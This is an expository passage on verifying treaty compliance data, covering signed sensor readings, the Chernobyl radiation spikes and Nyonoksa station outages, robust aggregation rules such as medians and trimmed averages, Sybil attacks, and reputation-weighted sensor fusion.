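The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty brought signed data into a working verification system. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, collects data from a worldwide network that includes about 80 radionuclide stations, which test the air for radioactive material. Two parties could protect such data with a shared secret key, but anyone who can check a message with that key can also forge one, so the method is unsuitable for 184 signatories. A 1996 Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures for multilateral treaties and their use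 at all critical stations.

Three years later, Sandia researchers tried this out by signing messages at an automated air sampler, sending them to a data centre and verifying them there (*Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, 1999). They also authenticated commands sent to the station, including one that changed its keys. Another Sandia paper, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), raised the concern that the data centre could be a single point of failure. The seven states in the example avoid that by each running a copy of the model.

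The signing should happen as close to the sensor as possible. Güralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual* describes a cryptographic card for digitisers, the devices that turn a sensor's signal into numbers. The card holds the secret key in hardware and signs a digest of each block of data. A receiver can use the signature to check which digitiser the block came from, but not what somebody has plugged into that digitiser.

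Who makes the keys also matters. In April 2026 the CTBTO scheduled a course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, on how to generate key pairs and install certificates at the stations. If the operator belongs to the host government and its key is the only one in use, the government under suspicion signs its own data. The signature still protects the data from hackers and rival states, but protecting them from the host as well would require a second key outside the host's control, as in Simmons's chain.

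### Authentic, accurate and complete

A signature secures only the first of these properties:

- A report is *authentic* if it came from the source it names and nobody has changed it since.
- A report is *accurate* if its content matches the facts.
- A set of reports is *complete* if it contains everything the member had to report.

If G runs a cable around its meter, or fools a sensor by heating it, the readings will be authentic but wrong. If G leaves its secret building out of the chip register, every line in the register can be authentic and accurate while 10,000 chips are missing. Signed serial numbers on the readings help a little, because the other states can see if one, say number 418, never arrived. But they can't see what the missing reading contained, and serial numbers can't reveal a building without a meter, because it produces no readings.

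Part of the confusion arises because "authentication" has two meanings. An American government task force, whose definition MacArthur and colleagues use, defined it as gaining appropriate confidence that the reported information "accurately reflects the true state of the monitored item". That meaning includes accuracy, which a signature does little to establish. Cryptographers use the word in the narrower sense given above. If a treaty promises "authenticated data" without defining the term, its members could expect very different things.

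*Range proofs* have the same limit as signatures. A range proof lets G show that a secret number lies between two bounds without revealing the number. G first publishes a *commitment*, a scrambled value that ties G to one number without disclosing it. To show that the number lies between 0 and 63, G commits to six binary digits, then proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the committed number.

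Suppose the treaty allows G 55 megawatts. G must then also prove that 55 minus its number lies between 0 and 63, which excludes anything above 55. With the true figure of 60, the difference is −5, which six binary digits can't represent, so G can't complete the proof. But G can commit to 50 instead. Its digits are 110010, the difference is 5, and the proof is valid. The proof is about a number that G chose, which may be unrelated to the current in G's cables. If the treaty required the meter to sign the commitment, G would need its bypass cable again to cheat.

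### The Chernobyl spikes

On 24 February 2022, hours after Russian troops seized the Chernobyl nuclear plant, radiation sensors in the surrounding exclusion zone began to report sharp rises. In all, 42 stations reported 63 spikes. The highest reading was 93 microsieverts per hour. That is slightly above the highest level outside the grounds of the Fukushima plant, within 80 kilometres of it, a month after the 2011 accident. The Ecocentre, the Ukrainian enterprise that runs the sensors, blamed the spikes on heavy military vehicles stirring up contaminated soil.

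Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher, analysed readings that another website had copied from the Ecocentre's public map. He argues in *What Really Happened in Chernobyl During the Beginning of the Russian Invasion?*, on his blog Reversemode, that someone probably fabricated the spikes. Much of his case is that dust can't explain them. The roads were damp, and the station at Kopachi reported its spike about 18 hours after a convoy had driven past. In April 2020, the worst forest fires in the zone's history lifted large amounts of radioactive caesium into the air, but the same network reported no spikes.

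A passing cloud of radioactive dust would also have left some dust behind, which would have kept the reading above its earlier level. But at one station the level rose from 1,760 to 8,790 nanosieverts per hour and was back at exactly 1,760 twenty minutes later.

Santamarta also estimated how much caesium the vehicles could have stirred up. At the Buryakovka station, the radiation level rose by 50 microsieverts per hour. Using figures for the dust that soldiers stir up when they dig trenches, which should overstate the dust from a road, he calculated about 0.03 becquerels of caesium per cubic metre of air. During the 2020 fires, another station measured 0.01 becquerels per cubic metre, and its radiation level never went above 1.5 microsieverts per hour that year. Three times as much caesium could hardly produce thirty times the radiation. He doesn't claim that the calculation is exact, but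 the gap is large enough that the conclusion would hold even with considerable error.

Santamarta's positive evidence for fabrication is the pattern of the spikes, since all 63 fall on just 13 timestamps. The journalist Kim Zetter, in Zero Day's *Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl* (2023), adds that groups of 7, 9 or 11 sensors often spiked at the same moment although they were miles apart, while closer sensors showed no spike. Santamarta thinks the most likely method was malicious code on the server that collected the readings, since tampering with dozens of sensors or their radio signals would have been far more work.

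This is weaker than the case against dust. Mike Wood of the University of Salford and four colleagues also rejected the dust explanation in 2022, but suggested that electromagnetic interference might have contributed. France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN, raised the possibility of a technical malfunction. Santamarta considers interference extremely unlikely given the sensors' electronics, and finds it odd that devices built for emergencies would malfunction together during an invasion. Power cuts don't explain the readings either, because the sensors run on batteries. But all the readings passed through one server, and an ordinary software fault there might also cause simultaneous errors in readings from distant sensors.

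Later in 2022, a mission led by Ukraine's nuclear regulator surveyed the area, including spots where sensors had spiked. Balashevska and colleagues published the results in *Preliminary assessment of the radiological consequences of the hostile military occupation* (2023). In *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'*, Santamarta reports that they found no trace of contamination from the supposed event and called the dust explanation "barely plausible". The survey is good evidence that the radiation never rose, because dust radioactive enough to cause the spikes should have left contamination behind. But it doesn't show whether a hacker or a malfunction caused the spikes, and Balashevska and colleagues left the cause open.

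Proof of fabrication also would not have identified the culprit. Zetter points out that both governments had access to the system and a possible motive. Russia could have wanted to support its claim that Ukraine was building a dirty bomb at Chernobyl, and Ukraine could have wanted to alarm the West.

Investigators might have learned much more if they had acted in time. Each sensor stores its last 12,800 readings, about 17 months' worth at one an hour. Until roughly the summer of 2023, they could have compared these stored readings with the published figures, but Santamarta knows of no attempt to read the sensors' memories. Some stations also had air filters that would have caught any radioactive dust, but landmines made collecting the filters dangerous. Ukraine says that Russian soldiers took the server's hard drive.

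If every sensor had signed its readings and someone outside the Ecocentre had checked the signatures, figures altered on the server would have failed the check. Valid signatures on the spikes would have let investigators concentrate on the sensors and on whoever held their keys.

During the episode, the IAEA assured the public that radiation had reached only 9 microsieverts per hour and posed no danger. According to Zetter, it was relying on incomplete information from Ukraine, and readings had already passed 90. If the spikes were false, the lower figure gave a more sensible impression, but only by luck.

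### The silence after Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion near Nyonoksa, a military test site on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five nuclear specialists. American analysts suspected that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Seven of the CTBTO's radionuclide stations were operating in Russia. Krzyzaniak (2019), in a timeline for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, records that the two nearest, Dubna and Kirov, went offline on 10 August. Bilibino, Peleduy and Zalesovo went offline on 13 August, leaving only two stations transmitting. By 20 August Peleduy and Bilibino were back online and sending the missing data. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) points out that the Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the missile test.

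Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues", as Webb (2019) reports in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*. On 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was voluntary and that the CTBTO had no mandate over weapons development. His argument defends withholding data, and Russia would not need that defence if network faults had stopped the transmissions.

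*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress. He found it "extraordinarily unlikely" that five stations would independently stop sending data within days of one another, and even less likely that they would do so within days of a nearby radiological accident.

The chance of several stations failing together depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each station has a 1% chance of failing in any four-day period. If failures are independent, the chance that exactly five of seven fail in the same period is 21 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99², or about one in 490 million. Now suppose that the stations share a network, and that a network fault silences five of them once in ten years. Ten years contain about 900 four-day periods, so the chance of such a fault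 in any one period is about one in 900, more than half a million times higher.

The published estimate therefore rules out five unrelated breakdowns, but not one accidental breakdown in something the five stations share, such as their network.

The better evidence against an honest fault is where and when the stations failed. *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (The Moscow Times, 2019) describes a simulation indicating that Dubna and Kirov went offline just before particles from the explosion were likely to reach them. A fault that struck two of the seven stations at random would hit the nearest two one time in 21. But real faults aren't random, and two stations in European Russia might well depend on the same equipment. Bilibino also fits the pattern poorly, since it lies in the Far East, far from the explosion. When Bilibino came back online,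 the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, praised the Russian operators for their "excellent cooperation".

Deliberate withholding still seems the more likely explanation, given the path of the plume, the ministry's motive and Ryabkov's remarks. But this judgement rests on motive and geography, and the odds that it is right are far lower than 490 million to one.

In Bushuev and Lasica's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019), the analyst Anne Pellegrino says that the stations whose data arrived late probably kept recording and only stopped transmitting. A week's delay doesn't weaken authentication if each station signs each reading as it records it, with a key that nobody can extract or misuse. But an operator who can sign anything could use that week to edit the readings and sign the edited versions.

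### What outside evidence adds

The outage did not keep the accident secret. Webb reports that analysts at the Middlebury Institute used satellite images and ship-tracking data to show that a vessel for nuclear cargo had been in the area. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert there, told The Independent that the international sensor network is too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. He also saw some value in the outage, and Bushuev and Lasica quote him as saying that "making guilty parties act guilty" is an underrated part of verification.

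European scientists set up an independent monitoring network called the Ring of Five in response to the Soviet Union's deception over the 1986 Chernobyl accident, according to BloombergQuint's *Russia's Last Nuclear Mishap Shows Cover-Ups Are Becoming Harder*. In 2017, stations in Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. AFP's *Russia confirms 'extremely high' readings of radioactive pollution* (2017) reports that Russia's weather service then confirmed very high concentrations in samples taken in the southern Urals in late September. Measurements by neighbouring countries make it hard for a government to claim falsely that its air is clean.

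Outside evidence is valuable because the suspect doesn't control it and would have to make its lie fit several kinds of measurement. For example, faking a radiation spike on a server doesn't put caesium in the soil, so a soil test could reveal the lie.

But distant sensors provide less detail. The mix of isotopes in a plume can reveal what kind of device released it. Russia's weather service eventually listed four that it had detected near Nyonoksa, and Pollack notes that they confirmed nuclear fission but revealed little else. One of them, barium-139, has a half-life of about 83 minutes. After two days less than one atom in ten billion is left, so a station in Mongolia could not detect it. A Norwegian station did detect radioactive iodine, but Norway's authorities couldn't link it to the accident, and the wind had been blowing the other way. When one member controls every sensor near an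 event, the others may detect the event without being able to tell what it was.

G's secret data centre is harder to detect than a radioactive cloud because nothing from it drifts across a border. Apart from satellite images and any inspection, everything the six know about the building comes from G, and signing the data doesn't change that. A model that gave every device equal weight would let forty signed meters in G outweigh all six foreign satellites.

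## Robust combination: limiting what false readings can do

A good combining rule limits how far false readings can move the result, even when nobody knows which ones are false. Wagner (2004), in *Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks*, worked out how much protection the common rules give.

The setting is a field of cheap sensors, each with a secure line to a trusted base station. Nobody can forge or intercept a reading in transit, so the only remaining danger is a sensor that sends a false one. The seven states are in much the same position once they have agreed on each file and checked the signatures.

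### One false reading can move an average anywhere

In Wagner's example, a building switches on its air conditioning when the average temperature across all rooms passes a set level. An occupant who likes the cold holds a cigarette lighter under one sensor. That sensor's reading jumps by hundreds of degrees, the average rises, and the air conditioning starts.

To shift an average of *n* readings by an amount *d*, a liar has to misstate one reading by *n* × *d*. If all seven states estimate C's power draw, G can add 10 megawatts to the average by overstating its own estimate by 70. Hiding its own chips is slightly harder. Suppose the seven estimates of G's draw average 60 megawatts, and G's honest estimate would be 63. To bring the average down to 50, G would have to report −7 megawatts, an obviously false figure. But reporting zero would bring the average down to 51, hiding nine of the ten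 megawatts.

No protocol can stop a false reading from distorting an average, because the average is vulnerable however it is computed. Wagner imagines cryptographers who want to learn their average salary without revealing their own. Cryptography can keep every salary secret, but one cryptographer who enters a billion still ruins the answer. A false entry could do the same to an average computed in the private data centre that states might use to pool their secrets. *CRSF* (2026) presents a protocol for combining sensor readings that keeps honest readings private even if corrupted sensors collude with one dishonest server, but if the servers compute an average, a single false reading can still move it.

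The party that does the combining might also lie. In *SIA* (Przydatek, Song and Perrig, 2003), the combiner commits to all the readings before it proves its result, so the user can check a random sample and will probably notice a falsified answer. The seven states don't need this as long as each runs its own copy of the model.

### How much harm a given number of liars can do

Wagner treats a combining rule as a way to estimate a hidden quantity, such as G's true power draw, from noisy readings. The measure of accuracy is the *root-mean-square error*, the square root of the average squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical error. A rule is *(k, α)-resilient* if the worst attack on *k* readings raises this error to at most *α* times its normal size:

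error with *k* false readings ≤ *α* × normal error

For example, if a rule's typical error is normally 2 megawatts and the rule is (3, 1.5)-resilient, three false readings can raise that error to at most 3 megawatts. A smaller *α* is better. The average is not resilient for any finite *α*, even when *k* is one.

The *breakdown point* is the share of false readings beyond which liars can push the result to any value. It is one half for the median and zero for the average, since one false reading in a million is enough to move the average anywhere. The breakdown point doesn't measure how large the error can get below that share, so *α* is useful as well.

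Wagner considers three rules besides the average and the median. A *truncated average* forces every reading into an allowed range before averaging. A *5%-trimmed average* discards the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of readings and averages the rest. A *count* is the number of sources that answer yes to a question. The table shows all five rules applied to 100 independent sources, four of them dishonest. Each honest estimate of G's draw is typically off by 10 megawatts. For the count, each source would answer yes half the time if honest.

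| Rule | Typical error without liars | Typical error under the worst attack by four liars | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 MW | unlimited | 0 |
| Truncated average, range 0 to 100 MW | 1.0 MW | at most 5.0 MW | not informative, as the result can't leave the range |
| 5%-trimmed average | 1.0 MW | about 1.8 MW | 5% |
| Median | 1.25 MW | about 1.6 MW | 50% |
| Count | 5 sources | at most 9 sources | not informative, as each liar changes the count by at most one |

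The errors given here for the trimmed average and the median under attack differ from Wagner's because the paper's appendix contains a mistake. With 100 readings, it places the sorted values ten times too close together, so the 95th value in this example comes out 1.6 megawatts above the truth instead of about 16. Wagner's formulas give errors of 1.3 megawatts for the trimmed average and 2.0 for the median, which makes trimming look clearly better. With the standard formula, the two are about equally good against four liars. Against 20, the trimmed average breaks down, while the median is off by only about 5 megawatts.

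Truncation is a poor compromise because a wide range lets dishonest members distort the result substantially, while a narrow one prevents the system from registering unusual true values.

The median is also less precise when everyone is honest. Its variance is π/2 times that of the average, so it takes about 157 honest readings to match the precision of an average of 100. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which studies groups of automated monitors, confirms this loss of precision in simulations. It also finds that trimming 25% of the readings at each end gives a breakdown point of 25%. The Hodges-Lehmann estimator, a compromise between the median and the average, takes the median of the averages of all pairs of readings. Wagner gives its breakdown point as 29%, and its normal error is only a few percent larger than the average's.

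### Seven readings and up to four liars

Five percent of seven readings is less than one reading, so a 5% trim at each end would remove nothing and leave an ordinary average. A median is safer. Suppose the honest estimates of G's draw, from A to G in order, would be 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 and 63 megawatts, and that every liar reports zero.

| Liars | Readings in order | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
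| none | 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63 | 60 | 60 |
| G | 0, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 | 51 | 59 |
| E, F and G | 0, 0, 0, 57, 58, 59, 60 | 33 | 57 |
| D, E, F and G | 0, 0, 0, 0, 57, 58, 59 | 25 | 0 |

With three liars, the median is still no lower than the lowest honest reading. Pushing it lower takes four liars, because the middle reading and the three beneath it must all be false. Four liars can set the median to any value, and they would presumably choose 50 megawatts because zero would be implausible.

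So the median tolerates false readings from nearly half the sources. But this holds only if all the sources measure the same quantity, their honest errors are independent, and no dishonest party can add extra sources of its own. In a treaty, any of these assumptions could fail.

### When sources measure different things

Suppose D's satellite photographs a cooling tower on G's secret building an hour before G covers it with a tarpaulin. The other satellites pass later and see a warehouse. All seven reports are honest, but their median is "warehouse" unless the rule gives D extra weight for past accuracy. Wagner warns against using robust rules when one sensor may see something that the others can't. Similarly, a fire alarm shouldn't wait for half the building's detectors to sense smoke, even though this means that one person can set off a false alarm.

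An unusual reading may be the most important one, but *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* points out that a robust rule has to discard the reports that look most informative, because an adversary would forge those.

A data check can flag correct readings as errors, as happened with NASA's satellite measurements of ozone. The software marked any reading below 180 Dobson units (a measure of the ozone layer's thickness) as suspect. When the ozone hole opened over Antarctica, true readings fell below that limit. According to RealClimate (2017), the popular story that NASA missed the hole because it had rejected the data is mostly but not quite true. The software had flagged the readings without deleting them, so scientists could go back to them. The seven states should likewise keep every reading that their rule ignores.

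Control engineers have derived a condition that replaces the limit of one half when sensors measure different parts of a system. According to the survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a system can correct for *s* attacked sensors only if removing any 2*s* sensors would leave enough to determine the whole state. Detecting an attack requires less redundancy. In *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025), the condition for detecting *k* attacked sensors is that removing any *k* sensors would leave enough to determine the state.

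For example, suppose three satellites cover the north of G's territory and four cover the south, and the states need both figures to calculate the total. Removing any two satellites still leaves at least one over each half, so the system can correct false readings from one satellite and detect them from two. It can't correct them from two, because removing four satellites might take away all three in the north. Two false readings in the north would outnumber the one true reading there, and the southern satellites don't measure the north. If all seven satellites measured the same thing, the system could correct false readings from three.

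Federated learning runs into a similar problem, since honest members' model updates differ when their data do.

### When honest sources fail together

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, froze. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, the flight recorder shows the two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. As the aircraft sped up, the angle that triggers its stall protection fell below the frozen value. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute.

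The flight computers compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject one that differs too much. About a minute into the descent, they rejected the third sensor, which was the only one still working. The captain stopped the descent by pulling the stick all the way back, and had to keep pulling for almost an hour. On advice from technicians on the ground, the crew first switched off the unit connected to the working sensor, but nothing changed. The aircraft flew normally again only after they switched off one of the units with a frozen sensor, and it landed safely.

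A median would have done no better, because two of the three readings were wrong in the same way. All three sensors fly through the same cold, wet air and can fail together, so the tiny odds of independent failures are a poor guide to the risk, as with the Russian radiation stations that went silent. An Airbus A320 crashed in 2008 after a similar failure. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing the French investigation, reports that workers had rinsed the aircraft without shielding its sensors. Water got into at least two of the three and froze during the flight.

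G could cause such a failure without corrupting anyone. If it paints its secret building to look like a cold store, all six foreign satellites may misread it. All seven readings would then be wrong, even though only one state is dishonest.

Even a moderate correlation between honest errors greatly reduces the benefit of having many sources. If the errors of *n* sources have pairwise correlation *ρ*, their average is only as precise as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent sources. With 100 sources and a correlation of 0.25, that is about four independent sources. States would gain more from adding one new kind of sensor than from adding many more of the kind they already have.

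### When one member controls many sources

G's forty meters and the other states' six satellites make 46 sources, of which G controls 87%. A median over all of them gives G's answer, even though G is only one state in seven.

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research analysed the general problem. Participants appear in a computer network only under names, called *identities*, and the network has no direct way to determine how many separate *entities* are behind them. In a Sybil attack, one entity uses many identities and so gains many votes.

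The network could make false identities harder to create by requiring every identity to solve a computing puzzle within a time limit. But an entity with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten identities. Unless the network tests everyone at the same moment, one machine can also pass as any number of identities by taking the tests one after another. The network could instead admit a newcomer when enough existing members vouch for it. But if five members are enough, five dishonest ones can vouch for as many invented identities as they like. Douceur concludes that large networks can't reliably prevent the attack without a central authority that vouches for identities.

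Douceur calculates that if a system can tolerate a share *φ* of false identities and each dishonest entity can present *g* of them, the system can tolerate only a share *φ*/*g* of dishonest entities. For a median, which tolerates false identities up to half the total, five identities per dishonest member would lower the limit to one member in ten. This is a little pessimistic, because the invented identities also increase the total. If honest members present one identity each and dishonest members present five, the dishonest members hold half of all identities when they make up one in six of the members.

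Everyone knows which states signed a treaty, so G can't pose as several countries, but G can register any number of meters, companies and data centres. The seven should therefore count the tolerable share by controlling member, not by device. One way is to reduce each member's readings to a single figure and take the median of the seven figures, which gives G's forty meters the same weight as another member's single satellite.

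Counting by member protects the system from dishonest states but makes it more vulnerable to hackers who break into devices in several countries. Suppose seven states each have nine meters measuring the same quantity. A hacker needs 32 of the 63 meters to control a median over all of them. If the states first take a median within each country and then a median of the results, the hacker needs only 20, five in each of four countries. The states would have to decide whether they worry more about each other or about outsiders, and rivals under a treaty probably worry more about each other. Counting by member also requires knowing who controls each device, and G would have good reason to hide its ownership of a supposedly independent company.

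### When a small error changes the verdict

An error of two or three megawatts in the median can change the verdict, because a treaty needs a yes or a no. Suppose the limit for G is 58 megawatts. If everyone is honest, the seven readings have a median of 60, and G is in violation. If F and G both report 57, the readings become 57, 57, 57, 58, 59, 60 and 61, so the median falls to 58 and G is compliant. Neither false reading stands out, since A honestly reported 57 as well. On the A321, the frozen reading was only 0.3 degrees above the point at which the protection stepped in.

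Wagner's reasoning about the median also shows when false readings can't have changed a verdict. False values in *k* readings can move the median by at most *k* places in the sorted list. If at most two of the seven readings are false, the median had all seven been honest must lie between the second and sixth readings in the sorted list, here 57 and 60. A limit of 55 is below both, so two false readings can't have caused a finding of violation. A limit of 58 lies between them, so the states should order an inspection instead of relying on the median. This rule would be expensive if most members operated close to their limits, since nearly every report would then lead to an inspection.

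Some fusion methods show uncertainty more openly by having each source report a range instead of a single number. Marzullo's rule, for example, assumes that at most *f* of *n* sources are faulty and returns the smallest range that contains every point on which *n* − *f* sources agree. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) notes that this range is sure to contain the true value if the assumption holds, but that a slight change in the input can greatly change the output. Suppose A estimates G's draw at 50 to 56 megawatts, B at 56 to 66 and C at 62 to 70, and at most one is wrong. A and B agree on 56, and B and C agree on 62 to 66, so the rule returns 56 to 66. If A lowers its upper bound by 0.1, it no longer agrees with B, and the rule returns 62 to 66. If the limit is 60, this small change turns an unclear result into a finding of a violation.

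A later rule by Schmid and Schossmaier avoids the jump. It returns the range from the (*f* + 1)th highest lower bound to the (*f* + 1)th lowest upper bound, which is 56 to 66 in both cases. The Brooks-Iyengar algorithm, another method for ranges, picks the point that lies in the most ranges. *Quantum-Enhanced Distributed Sensor Fusion* (2026) gives its limit as false readings from fewer than a third of the sensors, so the limit of half doesn't apply to every robust rule.

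### Checking different measurements against each other

Although correlated errors do harm, known relationships between measurements can help detect false readings. Chan, Hsiao and colleagues (2011), in *Secure Distributed Data Aggregation*, point out that nobody can detect a source's lie about its own reading without some assumption about how the data are related. In a data centre, almost all the electricity ends up as heat, so if G's meters show 50 megawatts and thermal images suggest 60, something is wrong, even if each figure looks plausible by itself.

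A careful liar may still keep every reading within the normal margin of error. To expose such attacks, *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) proposes sending a machine small extra commands, chosen so that honest and falsified sensors should respond in visibly different ways. In the paper's simulations, this exposed attacks on a drone's satellite navigation and laser sensors. The method allows for the possibility that several sensors feeding the same estimate are compromised at once, but it relies on some sensors known to be secure.

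The nearest equivalent in the treaty would be to ask G to switch off a declared 10-megawatt site for an hour chosen by the others. The site's meter readings and the heat in the satellite images should then fall together. If the meters were only replaying last week's readings, those readings wouldn't fall. A live meter with a bypass cable would be harder to catch, since its reading would fall too, though perhaps by less than the heat.

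## Reputation: weighting members by past conduct

A median gives G the same influence on every report, even if the other six caught it lying last year. A *reputation system* scores each member on its record and uses the score to decide how much its next report counts. Buyers and sellers on online auction sites rate each other this way, and engineers later adapted the idea to networks of cheap sensors.

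Ganeriwal and Srivastava (2004) explain in *Trustworthy Sensor Networks* why sensor networks need reputation systems. A very cheap sensor can't be tamper-proof, so an attacker who steals one can sign false readings with its key. Neighbouring sensors, however, may notice that the readings no longer fit their own.

### From observations to a score

In Ganeriwal and Srivastava's scheme, every sensor runs a *watchdog*, a program that observes neighbouring sensors and classes their actions as cooperative or uncooperative. The sensor uses this record to score each neighbour on how likely it is to cooperate next time, and stops working with any neighbour whose score is below a threshold. For example, two sensors might spot a car and send its position to a relay, which combines their reports. If the relay keeps passing on false positions, its score falls and the two sensors switch to another relay.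 Operators can set a lower threshold for finding the hottest spot in a room than for detecting intruders, where false data could do more harm.

The score itself comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who designed it for online commerce:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad reports a member has made so far. The formula treats each member as having a fixed but unknown probability of reporting correctly. Before the first report, it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so a newcomer scores 1/2. One good report raises the score to 2/3, and a total of 98 good reports with no bad ones raises it to 99/100.

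As ElSalamouny (2009) points out, the model assumes that this probability never changes. That may be roughly true of a worn-out thermometer, but G chooses when to lie. Suppose it files 98 good reports and then 10 false ones. Its score is (98 + 1) / (98 + 10 + 2) = 0.90, which still looks excellent. After the 98 good reports, G would have to file 99 false ones in a row before its score fell below one half.

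The usual remedy is to discount old reports. With a factor of 0.9, the counts of good and bad reports both shrink by a tenth at each step before the new report is added. After 98 good reports, the good count is about 10 instead of 98, and the score is 11/12, or about 0.92. If the next ten reports are false, the good count shrinks to 3.49 and the bad count grows to 6.51, so the score falls to 4.49/12, or about 0.37. Storj Labs (2022), which stores files on other people's computers, uses the same kind of discount to rate those computers.

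The discount penalizes honest members whose instruments fail. Suppose members ignore any state that scores below 0.8, and a faulty instrument spoils two of C's reports in a row. Without the discount, C's score falls from 0.99 to 0.97 and its reports still count. With the discount, its score falls from 0.92 to 0.76, and the others ignore C until it has filed three correct reports. If the fault lasts for ten reports, C needs 15 correct ones to get back above 0.8, which takes nearly four years if it reports every quarter.

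Designers disagree about whether old or recent conduct should count for more. Sen's *A Survey on Reputation and Trust-Based Systems for Wireless Communication Networks* (2010) describes a system called CORE that gives more weight to old conduct, so that a rare lapse by an honest device does little damage. CONFIDANT gives more weight to recent conduct, so that a device can't misbehave while relying on its old reputation. Ganeriwal and Srivastava also give reports less weight as they age, and they don't try to distinguish malice from malfunction. A brief fault should average out, and a permanently broken sensor is treated like a dishonest one because it does as much harm. That is sensible for a sensor that costs a few dollars, but a state that loses its say in a treaty because of a broken meter will care a great deal about being treated as dishonest.

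All of this requires a way to tell good reports from bad ones. Sensor networks usually compare each reading with those from neighbouring sensors. A common test counts a reading as bad if it lies more than three standard deviations from the group's estimate. If the standard deviation is 2 megawatts, any reading within 6 megawatts of the estimate passes. G could therefore understate its power draw by 5 megawatts in every report, enough to power about 5,000 chips, and each false report would improve its score.

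The comparison can also penalise a member for being right. When D's satellite recorded the cooling tower before G covered it, D's report disagreed with those of the other six, and a watchdog would have marked it as bad. Sen points out that any misbehaviour must have a first witness, who always deviates from the general opinion. He recommends giving a deviating report less influence without punishing whoever made it. D would keep its good reputation under that rule, but the others would still overlook the tower.

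### Estimating the truth and the members' reliability together

A score for each member is most useful if it measures how accurate the member is. Suppose A's estimates of G's power draw are typically off by 1 megawatt and B's by 2. The best way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its squared error, so A counts four times as much as B. For sources with readings *x*ᵢ and typical errors *σ*ᵢ, the estimate is

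Σ(*x*ᵢ / *σ*ᵢ²) / Σ(1 / *σ*ᵢ²)

Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues prove in *Credibility Propagation for Robust Data Aggregation in WSNs* (2014) that, if errors are independent and normally distributed, weighting each reading by the inverse of its source's error variance minimizes the variance of the combined estimate. But nobody knows these error variances in advance, because measuring them would require the true values that the sources are supposed to supply.

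*Iterative filtering* avoids this problem by estimating both at once. The algorithm starts with the plain average of all readings. It measures how far each source's readings are from that average and gives the closer sources more weight. It then computes a new, weighted average and repeats these steps until the result stops changing. Unreliable sources lose influence in each round, and no one has to identify them beforehand.

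The algorithm is most vulnerable at the start, when it takes a plain average of all the reports. *Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015), by Rezvani and colleagues, describes an attack in which all but one of the colluders report extreme values, pulling that average away from the truth. The remaining colluder reports almost exactly what the distorted average will be, so the algorithm rates it the most reliable source and settles on its value.

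Two dishonest states among the seven are enough to do this. Suppose G's true draw is 60 megawatts, and A to E honestly report it as 57, 58, 59, 60 and 61. F reports 5, and G reports 50. The plain average is 350 / 7 = 50, which matches G's report. The honest states appear to be off by 7 to 11 megawatts, F by 45, and G by nothing. If the algorithm weights each source by the inverse of its squared distance from the average, G's weight is infinite. If G had reported 50.1, it would still have about 2,000 times the weight of the other six combined. The estimate ends up near 50, and the 10,000 hidden chips go undetected. The median of the same seven reports is 58.

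Nobody will believe F's figure, but F only has to distort the first round. The attack requires G to predict the average, so the states might keep their reports sealed until all have arrived. This would give only limited protection, because G still gets roughly 15 times the weight of everyone else combined if its prediction is a megawatt off.

Rezvani and colleagues fix this by starting the algorithm from a better first guess than the plain average. In the example, starting from the median of 58 would have put G eight megawatts from the first guess and left it with little weight. Their 2014 method also rates each sensor by how plausible its readings would be if the other sensors had produced them. It then removes sensors whose errors don't follow the bell-shaped distribution of ordinary noise.

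They tested it on a day of temperature readings from 23 weather stations at the Great St Bernard Pass in the Alps, after making a fifth of the stations malicious. In one test, these stations sent random values. In the other, they reported the lowest allowed temperature most of the time and the highest at chosen moments. The table shows how many degrees each attack moved the result on average.

| Method | Random values | Coordinated extremes |
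|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| Three older iterative filters | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.27 |
| Rezvani and colleagues' method | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The decoy attack that F and G used is different from both of these. Rezvani and colleagues tested it on artificial data, with up to eight colluders among 23 sensors. Their method's error stayed close to what it was without an attack, while the least vulnerable of the older filters did clearly worse.

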